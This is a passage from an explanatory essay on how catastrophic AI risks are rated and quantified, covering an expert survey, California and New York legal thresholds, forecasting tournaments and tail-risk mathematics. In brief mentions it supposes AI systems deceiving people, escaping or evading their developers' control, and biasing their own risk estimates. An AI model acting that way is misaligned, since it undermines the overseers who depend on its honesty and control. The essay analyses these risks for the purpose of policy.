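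The scale covers ten areas of harm: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. MIT FutureTech, the research group that hosts the results, gives the full definitions. These are four of the ten:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
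|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | at most minor injuries | under $10,000 | at most minor violations | at most a contained breach of basic data |
| 2. Minor | injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | election interference and widespread misinformation | identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | systematic voter suppression | identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
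| 4. Severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | authoritarian takeover | data on more than 1 million people, or worse |
| 5. Catastrophic | more than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | global democratic collapse | global loss of privacy |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. These five had the highest average severity:

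| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | The same, with pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" includes an AI system's ability to deceive people or design weapons, whether harm comes from misuse, accident or the system's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means that developers or states race each other and release unsafe systems. The pragmatic safeguards reduced the average severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points, but all 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. The chance also stayed above 10% for environmental harm (12%) and for inequality and unemployment (11%).

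When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other risk. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this list but 20th by severity. The experts considered the public and AI users most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and gave most responsibility for dealing with these risks to general-purpose AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors.

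These percentages cover more than the chance of a million deaths, because a risk could also reach the top level through financial loss. Saeri and colleagues say that some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year, and a risk costing $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion in five years. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Much of the difference probably comes from the definition, but some may come from who was asked. Domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than successful forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

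The bands for money and property damage both leave a gap. A financial loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues explain that "catastrophic" losses originally started at $10 billion, and that they raised this threshold after a pilot test without extending the "severe" band. The November 2025 outage, estimated to have cost $5 billion to $15 billion, would be severe at the low estimate and fall in the gap at the high one. Experts who expected losses in the gap had to round up or down, and rounding up would have increased the reported chance of catastrophe.

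The levels are also hard to compare across areas. A leak of two million people's data is rated severe, the same level as half a million deaths, while election interference is rated minor. Saeri and colleagues admit that the levels may not match, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. When a risk could cause several types of harm, experts had to use the highest level, so a disaster that was severe in all ten areas would count the same as one that was severe in only one.

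Average severity has the weakness that Cox found in matrices, because it treats ranks as quantities. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm, killing fewer than 100 people, averages 3. So does a risk with equal chances of negligible harm and a catastrophe that kills more than a million. System A would kill 50 people in five years and score 3, while System B would score about 1.0002. In the survey, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same average but quite different chances of catastrophe. The study also reports the full distributions, which are more useful than the averages for this reason.

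The scale does not cover harm to AI systems themselves, and the experts found that risk difficult to rate. Saeri and colleagues left it out of their main figures and warned that its low ratings do not show it is unimportant. The study probably also undercounts harm to animals.

### Deaths and dollars

Any scale that lists deaths beside money lets readers calculate a dollar amount per death. The survey's top level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which comes to $100,000 per death. California and New York have written similar pairs of thresholds into law.

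SB 53, California's September 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in property damage (AGORA's copy, *California SB 53*, 2025). The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The law excludes risks from information easily available from sources other than AI models, so in effect it compares the harm with what would have happened without the model.

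New York's RAISE Act originally set its limit at 100 people or $1 billion, according to PYMNTS. A 2026 amendment replaced the whole text, and the version published by the New York State Senate has the same figures as California's law. It adds that a fall in share value doesn't count as property damage. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's April 2026 copy of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

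| Source of the cut-off | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, start of "severe" | 100 deaths | $100 million | $1 million |
| Survey, start of "catastrophic" | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| SB 53, earlier draft | 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53, as enacted | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
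| RAISE Act, original version | 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $10 million |
| RAISE Act, current version | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |

The figures in the last column differ by a factor of 200, and even within the survey a death is valued at a tenth as much at the top level as at the one below. The earlier draft of SB 53 appears in an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The implied value of a life doubled when legislators lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50 and left the dollar amount unchanged, though it seems unlikely that they had changed their minds about what a life is worth.

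Strictly, none of these figures measures how bad one harm is compared with another. A legislator could vote for SB 53 while believing that 51 deaths are far worse than $1 billion of damage, because the law requires only that both be bad enough to count. The survey's figure comes closer, because its scale is meant to compare different harms and the researchers average the levels. But that average gives every harm on a level the same score, whether it barely passes the cut-off or far exceeds it.

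Cut-offs also create odd results for incidents close to them. An incident that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property is not catastrophic under either law, but one that seriously injures 51 people is. System A could kill ten users a year in separate accidents and never meet the threshold. A million deaths from System B would easily exceed the severity threshold if one of the listed causes were involved. It is less clear whether a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 is "material", because neither law sets a minimum probability.

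## Where the probabilities come from

A law that set a minimum probability for catastrophic risk would have to specify which event the probability refers to. The same AI system can look harmless or almost certain to kill someone, depending on whether the analyst calculates the probability per conversation, per user or per year. Some of the worst possible events have never happened, so any probability for them has to come from someone's judgement.

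### Conversations, users and years

Suppose one in every 10 million conversations with a chatbot leads to a death. The chatbot has 10 million users, who each have 100 conversations a year, or a billion in all.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| One conversation leads to a death | 1 in 10 million |
| A particular user dies this year | 1 in 100,000 |
| A particular user dies within 50 years | about 1 in 2,000 |
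| At least one user dies this year | practically certain |

The expected loss is 100 deaths a year whichever row the analyst starts from, as long as they multiply by the right number of conversations or users. The choice of row matters when someone compares a probability alone with a limit. Under a rule that ignored any harm less likely than 1 in a million, the chatbot would pass if its developer reported the risk per conversation and fail if it reported the risk per user per year. The developer could also lower the risk per conversation without preventing any deaths. If it added the chatbot to a weather app and people had another billion harmless conversations, the risk per conversation would halve, but 100 people would still die.

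Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, compare the ambiguity of a risk probability to that of a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain could mean that it rains on 40% of such days, or that it will rain for 40% of today, in which case rain is certain. They call it "risk hacking" when a company picks whichever interpretation suits it. The EU's AI Act gives companies an opportunity to do this, because a provider whose system falls in a listed high-risk area can avoid the high-risk classification by judging that the system poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues would require estimates under several interpretations.

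They also warn about harms missing from a company's data. Someone who equates probability with observed frequency could assign zero probability to a harm nobody has recorded, which rewards companies for recording little. At the chatbot's true rate, a million logged conversations would probably contain no deaths. But finding no deaths in a log of that size can't rule out a rate of 3 in a million, which would mean 3,000 deaths a year.

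### Harms that are certain or build up slowly

Some harms can be assessed without estimating a probability. System A will kill about 10 people this year unless someone stops it, though no one knows who they will be. The formula can handle this by setting the probability to 1, but an assessment limited to what might go wrong could miss it. The AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, and Gasiola and colleagues point out that this ban depends on the severity of the intrusion, not its probability.

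Harms that build up gradually are harder to fit into the formula. Most writing on existential risk from AI describes a sudden disaster, such as a superintelligent system (one much more capable than people) escaping human control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis, in which abrupt, large-scale events cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh's alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change is similar, since each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

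Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might survive any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to deal with.

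An analyst who assesses such disruptions one at a time will miss most of the danger. Suppose there are five, each with a 30% chance of happening and a loss of 1 unit. Their expected losses add up to 1.5 units. Suppose also that all five together would cause a collapse with a loss of 10,000 units. If the disruptions are independent, the collapse has a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, and adds 24 units of expected loss. If each disruption raises the chance of the next to 60%, the probability is about 3.9% and the collapse adds 389 units.

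Kasirzadeh gives no probabilities for the accumulative hypothesis, and the scenario depends on disruptions arriving faster than people can repair the damage. Societies often recover from frauds, blackouts and recessions. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but assumes that fragility still increases overall, which is the assumption a sceptic should question.

Slow harms also make it difficult to define the event a forecaster should predict. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes people permanently losing control of their future by gradually coming to depend on AI, without any decisive incident. A forecaster asked whether this will happen by 2100 would need a test for when the loss had become permanent, and people living through it might disagree about whether it had.

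### Asking experts

When there are no records to count, analysts often ask experts. Structured expert elicitation is a set of procedures for doing this carefully. The organisers first define the event precisely and train the experts in calibration, so that events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. The experts give their estimates, often as a range, and may revise them after seeing other people's reasons, as in the Delphi survey of AI risks. Touzet and colleagues recommend diverse panels so that individual biases, such as overestimating the chance of events recently in the news, partly cancel out.

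For AI, the organisers usually split a disaster into steps. They might ask experts how likely a criminal is to get past a bank's defences with the help of a model that got a certain score on a hacking test. A computer then draws values at random from the experts' ranges thousands of times to produce a range for the total damage.

Few experts know both AI and a field such as biological weapons, and Jackson and colleagues report that experts struggle to give informed judgements without data to start from. Some researchers have therefore asked language models to play the part of experts, and in some studies the models' estimates were close to those of human experts. The method is partly circular, because it uses AI systems to estimate how dangerous AI systems are, and a more capable model might have reason to bias its estimates.

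The way analysts combine the answers can matter as much as the answers. The mean can be far higher than the median (the middle answer), as it is for the three System B estimates. An analyst who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should use the mean, even if one expert's answer accounts for most of it.

### Chains of conditional probabilities

It may be easier to estimate the steps that lead to a disaster than the disaster itself. The probability of the whole chain is

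P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a chain in which a dangerous AI activity has real effects, the effects spread, people fail to stop them, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, recovery fails, and the outcome is existential. They insist that each transition needs its own evidence, and they don't estimate any of the probabilities. The probability of an existential outcome is very sensitive to the estimate for each transition. If all six have a 50% chance, it is 1.6%, and if all six have an 80% chance, it is 26%.

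A common mistake is to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had not happened. Suppose an AI-assisted cyberattack has five steps, and experts give the attacker a 20% chance at each. Multiplying these gives 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But the experts may have said 20% because they don't know how good the AI model is. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it is very capable and succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and an 80% chance that it is weak and succeeds 2.5% of the time. The average for each step is still 20%, but the chance that the whole attack succeeds is about 0.2 × 0.9⁵, or 12%, which is almost 400 times as high.

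Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume the steps in a chain are independent, and that this is rarely justified, because an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling the links between steps takes a lot of work, since five steps have 10 pairs that might be linked and ten steps have 45. Repeated attempts are not independent either. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who learns from 100 failed emails before sending the next one. A chain also covers only one route to disaster, so even a correct estimate is only a lower limit on the total risk.

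In the cyberattack example, the average risk is 12%, but the actual risk is either 59% or almost zero. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when the inputs to a chain are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, and Bates thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. For someone who has to decide now, the average is still the right number to put into the expected loss formula, because they don't know which case they are in. The spread matters because it shows how much they could gain by finding out.

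### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament to find out whether forecasters could agree about existential risk. The 169 participants estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were subject experts, and others were "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. Because nobody could be rewarded after an extinction for having predicted it, the organisers paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted the others' forecasts.

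These were the estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, as reported in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor:

| | Lower quarter of answers below | Median | Upper quarter of answers above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

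Months of argument changed few minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so some of the disagreement was probably about how dangerous the world is in general. The participants were not a random sample, and half of the experts dropped out. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that pays a lot of attention to existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

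The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds (such as "1 in 1,000") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject, but the organisers had not tested this.

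By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 an AI system performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the short-term questions, because they also overestimated progress in some areas, such as capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk, so the results don't show whether 3% or 0.38% is closer to the truth.

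In 2025 the institute also started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 with those from April and May 2026. On a ten-level scale of how much a technology changes society, the average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. About three-quarters of the participants changed their forecasts by one level or less. Forecasts seem to have moved more than in the tournament, but the question is about AI's importance, not its danger.

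The panel's question about artificial general intelligence shows how hard it is to define an event. The experts predicted the year when most of the panel would agree that it exists, and the median expert expects this by 2050, if it happens this century. According to a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its first report on the panel in 2025 after a critic pointed out a mistake involving a question of this kind.

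### Whether governments should use these forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor think that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They describe three ways to justify a probability. One is to count similar events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Another is to calculate it from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but the danger from AI depends on future technology and politics. The third is personal judgement, which a forecaster could justify with a good track record.

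But a forecaster's track record is weak evidence of how well they estimate the probabilities of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster would overestimate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better. Some scoring rules even encourage forecasters to overestimate small probabilities, because the penalty is infinite for giving a probability of zero to something that then happens.

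They also make the political argument that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that "experts feel that the risk is 3%" is a weak one. They prefer policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development.

Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, is one of several people who have replied. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* argues that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful for policy, partly because numbers make it possible to check who has been right about AI progress. That is true, but the tournament's results suggest that such checks don't show who is right about extinction.

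*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), published the year before the essay, made a stronger case for using such numbers. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to rely on, but their judgement still deserved to count. When people can't avoid a choice because doing nothing is itself an option, they have to use whatever rough probabilities they have. A government that refuses to estimate the risk from AI will still either restrict AI or not, and either decision makes sense only if the risk is within a certain range.

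The uncertainty also affects Narayanan and Kapoor's position. In a comment on the essay in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident that restrictions would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. Englander agreed that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, which is a reasonable rule for protecting freedom but doesn't reduce the risk.

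Another commenter pointed out that a forecast depends on what the forecaster expects people to do about the danger. If astronomers were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but the deflection would still be necessary. A 3% forecast of extinction by AI could likewise mean that the danger is small, or that it is large and the forecaster expects governments to deal with most of it. A government considering a policy would need separate estimates with and without it.

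### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a careful calculation can contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the probability if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)

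Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

This probability is about one in a million, 1,000 times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, the expected loss rises from 1 death to about 1,000. The allowance for mistakes resembles the "other" scenario in reactor studies, but it covers faulty reasoning as well as accidents that nobody thought of.

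A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is not pessimistic. One study that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

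Their main example is a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would consume the Earth. A safety analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, there would be a 0.3% chance of at least one. The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth had survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be around to notice if it had not. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was lower than the original, so the flaw had not hidden a real danger, but it did show that experts could overlook one.

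*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same point to court cases. It mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰, though no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

The weak part of the calculation is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues admit that this is very hard to estimate, and chose 1 in 1,000 only as an illustration. If it were one in a billion, the total would be one in a billion too. A flawed proof that something is safe leaves readers with what they would have believed without the proof, and doesn't make the thing dangerous. This is why their reasoning doesn't forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no known way that it could, and not dropping it seems just as likely to.

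Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own reasoning. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and the report's figure was right, the estimate would be 0.9 × one in a billion + 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in 10 million, which is still 100 times the report's figure. A second, independent argument would reduce the risk of error more than rechecking the first.

In AI safety, the chance that an argument is mistaken matters most when someone claims that a risk is almost zero. A 1 in 1,000 chance of error would hardly change an estimate like 3%. Allowing for error lowers very high estimates instead of raising them, so someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will cause a disaster should be less confident.

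### Ranges instead of single numbers

A person who can't choose between 0.01% and 5% could report the whole range, which philosophers and statisticians call an imprecise probability. Unlike a single estimate in the middle, the range doesn't imply that any value in it is more likely than another. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that scoring rules for forecasts don't allow ranges. The rules are based on the assumption that each person believes in one number, so someone with a wide range of views has to average them.

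If the disaster would kill a million people, a probability between 0.01% and 5% gives an expected loss of between 100 and 50,000 deaths. Even a range this wide may be enough to make a decision. A safeguard that halved the risk would save between 50 and 25,000 lives on average. Wherever the true probability lies in the range, the safeguard is the better choice if a government could save 30 lives by spending the same money on hospitals, and the worse choice if it could save 30,000.

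If hospitals would save 1,000 lives, the safeguard is better only when the risk is above 0.2%, because halving a 0.2% risk also saves an expected 1,000 lives. This makes the experts' task easier, since they only have to judge whether the risk is above or below 0.2%.

Jackson and colleagues suggest building several risk models with different assumptions and comparing the results. The estimated damage might differ between models while the same safeguard reduces it most in all of them, which is enough for choosing between safeguards. Someone deciding whether a system is safe would need the upper end of the range of estimates. Gasiola and colleagues note that the upper end may overstate a risk and the lower end may understate it, and a company that assesses its own system has an obvious reason to prefer the lower end.

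When the range of probabilities doesn't show which option is better, people need another rule. They could choose the option that does best at the worst end of the range. This applies Wald's minimax rule to probabilities, so Savage's complaint that minimax is too pessimistic applies here too. They could also treat both options as acceptable, but then a government could justify either choice with the same evidence.

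Someone also has to choose the ends of the range, which are as hard to justify as a single number. In the hospital example, suppose hospitals would save 30,000 lives and the government plans for the worst end of the range. It would choose the hospitals if the range stopped at 5%. If another expert joined the panel and estimated 20%, the safeguard would be expected to save up to 100,000 lives, and the government would choose it instead.

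## Rare events with very large losses

A wider range of probabilities helps only people who take small probabilities seriously, and many don't. Multiplying probability by magnitude corrects for this neglect, which is the best argument for the formula. But the resulting average doesn't show how bad the worst years are, and if the possible losses have no limit, a tiny probability of a huge loss can outweigh everything else.

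### Small chances that people round down to zero

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) lists experiments in which people treated small chances as zero. Jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. Many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than a risk-free one. In another experiment, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

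Multiplying probability by magnitude avoids the mistake of treating a small chance as zero. Suppose engineers could remove System B's 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing a million people, at a cost of $20 million a year. The repair would save 10 lives a year on average, or one for every $2 million, which is as good as spending $20 million a year to prevent all of System A's deaths. A manager who rounded the chance down to zero would refuse to pay for it.

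Observation often can't replace calculating a risk. Hansson notes that studies of disease can reliably detect only increases of about 10% or more in how often a disease occurs. For a common disease such as lung cancer, with a lifetime risk of roughly 10%, that is an extra risk of 1 in 100. Proposed limits for deadly risks are usually 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, so a substance could exceed them a thousand times over without anyone noticing the extra deaths.

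### The worst 1% of years

Banks and insurers often report value at risk alongside the expected loss. Value at risk is the loss they expect to exceed in only a stated share of years, such as 1%. Conditional value at risk is the average loss in those worst years.

| Deaths per year | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all years | 10 | 10 |
| Value at risk (exceeded in at most 1% of years) | 10 | 0 |
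| Average over the worst 10% of years | 10 | 100 |
| Average over the worst 1% of years | 10 | 1,000 |
| Average over the worst 0.001% of years | 10 | 1,000,000 |

The worst 1% of every 100,000 years is 1,000 years. For System B, one of those years has a million deaths and the other 999 have none, so the average is 1,000 deaths a year.

B's value at risk is zero because its disaster is rarer than the cut-off. A regulator who set limits on value at risk would approve B and reject A. The regulator could also approve 2,000 independent systems like B. Together they would have about a 2% chance each year of at least one disaster, so their combined value at risk would be a million deaths.

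Conditional value at risk avoids that problem, but the analyst has to choose what share of the worst years to count. B is 10 times as bad as A over the worst 10% of years, and 100 times as bad over the worst 1%. The measure's accuracy also depends on the estimate of the disaster's probability. If B's true chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, the figure for the worst 1% would be 10,000 deaths.

Beninson and Lindell, in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, show that an average can be a poor guide to what will happen. A German study estimated that one kind of reactor accident had a yearly probability of 2 in 100 billion per reactor and would give the population a total radiation dose of 420 million man-rem, the sum of everyone's individual doses. The expected dose is 0.008 man-rem a year, but the standard deviation is about 1,900, more than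 200,000 times as large. A hospital can plan around the expected number of traffic accidents because the actual number will be close to it. The expected radiation dose can't be used this way, because the actual dose will be either zero or 420 million man-rem.

This is a good reason not to compare B's 10 expected deaths with a count of actual deaths, as some reports do, but a weaker reason not to use the average when choosing between systems, since the person choosing still has to weigh a million deaths against their small probability. Beninson and Lindell note that most authors would give large losses extra weight at very low probabilities, for example by raising severity to a power above 1 before multiplying. Farmer's line for reactors, which required a release ten times larger to be about 30 times rarer, implies a power of about 1.5. On that scale A scores about 32 and B scores 10,000.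 But 100 people who die in one accident would then count for ten times as much as 100 people who die separately, which is hard to explain to the second group's families.

### Heavy tails

B has only one possible disaster. Wars, pandemics and financial crashes come in all sizes, and their sizes often roughly follow a power law:

chance of a loss of at least x = (m / x)^α

where m is the smallest loss and α determines how quickly larger losses become rarer. If α is 2, a loss ten times larger is 100 times rarer. If α is 1, it is only ten times rarer. Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed or fat-tailed. People's heights, in contrast, have a thin tail, and nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult.

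If losses follow a power law with smallest loss m and tail exponent α, the average loss is αm / (α − 1). If the smallest loss is 10 deaths, the average is 20 deaths when α is 2 and 110 when α is 1.1. When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite.

The expected loss from disasters can be infinite even if every possible disaster kills a finite number of people. Suppose that every year there is a 1 in 10 chance of a disaster that kills 10 people, a 1 in 100 chance of one that kills 100, a 1 in 1,000 chance of one that kills 1,000, and so on. Each size adds one death to the expected loss, so if there is no largest size, the sum grows without limit. The mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli found the same pattern in 1713 in a coin game, now called the St Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles with each toss until the coin lands heads.

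In practice, something usually limits the loss. Beninson and Lindell point out that a reactor can't release more radioactive iodine than it contains. If the largest disaster in the example kills a billion people, there are nine sizes and the expected loss is 9 deaths a year.

Past averages are misleading. A typical century would have ten disasters that kill 10 people and one that kills 100, an average of 2 deaths a year. An analyst who relied on that record would underestimate the true average by more than three-quarters. A century has roughly a 10% chance of including a disaster that kills at least 1,000 people, and one that killed 1,000 would raise the average to 12. The recorded average is therefore below the true average in most centuries and above it in a few.

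Carpenter and colleagues call the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem".

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that limited data can make an expected loss infinite even when the underlying risk has a thin tail. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in about two centuries. The extra unit is worth more if people are poorer by then, so its value depends on

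average of e^(−ηY)

where Y is the growth in consumption (on a logarithmic scale) and η measures how strongly people dislike risk. If Y follows a bell curve whose spread is known, this average is finite.

But nobody knows the spread, so it has to be estimated from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the spreads that fit the data produces a distribution with a power-law tail. When the spread is known, the chance of a result more than five standard deviations below the mean is about 1 in 3.5 million. When it is estimated from 100 observations, the chance of a result more than five estimated standard deviations below the mean is about 1 in 800,000. With ten observations, it is about 1 in 3,700. More data makes the tail thinner, but the tail still follows a power law for any finite number of observations.

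As Y falls, e^(−ηY) grows exponentially, while the probability shrinks only as a power of Y. Their product eventually grows without limit, so the average is infinite. Taken literally, this would mean people should give up almost everything they have today to protect the future.

Weitzman doesn't take this result literally. The paper limits the loss with a figure like the value economists put on a human life, applied to civilisation as a whole. The results then depend heavily on that figure, which nobody knows how to set. Weitzman concludes that the vaguer the small probabilities of disaster are, the less safe it is to ignore them. The paper's guesses, which Weitzman calls extremely crude, are a 5% chance that the world eventually warms by more than 10°C and a 1% chance that it warms by more than 20°C.

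Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. One is that zero consumption is infinitely bad, which implies that a society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10²⁰. Nordhaus thinks near-zero consumption is extremely bad but not infinitely so.

Weitzman's result also requires a very fat tail. Nordhaus studied falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and most estimates of the power (α in the formula above) were between 2 and 5. With a power of 3, the result would require people to be more averse to risk than economists normally observe. Nordhaus also used Antarctic ice cores to argue that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by at most about 12°C.

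These replies address the infinite result better than they address the danger of catastrophe. Warming of 12°C is already in the range that Weitzman considers catastrophic. The countries whose output collapsed after 1950 could trade with others and receive aid, which might not be possible in a worldwide collapse. In a later article, Weitzman (2011) emphasizes the simple ideas behind the approach more than the technical details.

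Nordhaus's most useful suggestion is a test for whether the tail matters. Suppose a city bans building within 100 metres of a fault line after considering only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year. Planners can repeat the analysis with cut-offs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the safe distance stops changing, they can stop. If it keeps increasing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the result depends on the cut-off, and there is no best policy. Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet shown climate change to be a case of this kind, but that other dangers, including asteroids and "robotic enslavement", were reason to keep looking for one.

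### Averaging over many decisions

The usual argument for minimising expected loss is that it works out best in the long run. In an example from Hansson, experts expect 300 traffic deaths a year in a region if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Chance largely evens out over so many accidents, so making seat belts compulsory will almost certainly save about 100 lives a year.

Choosing the option with the lowest expected loss does not reliably minimize actual losses in a single decision about a rare event. Hansson compares a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 50 people with a 1 in 10 chance of killing one. The expected losses are 0.05 and 0.1 deaths, but nobody can know in advance which option will kill fewer people. Hansson sees no compelling reason to choose the lower expected loss in a decision that stands alone. A government could instead minimize expected losses across a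 large group of decisions, such as all car safety regulations, so that the errors even out.

The group would have to be enormous for risks like System B's. About 100 disasters would have to happen before the average number of deaths was typically within 10% of the expected figure, which would take 10 million years for System B. Other losses can't average out at all, because a nuclear war or human extinction could end the series of decisions over which people hoped to average.

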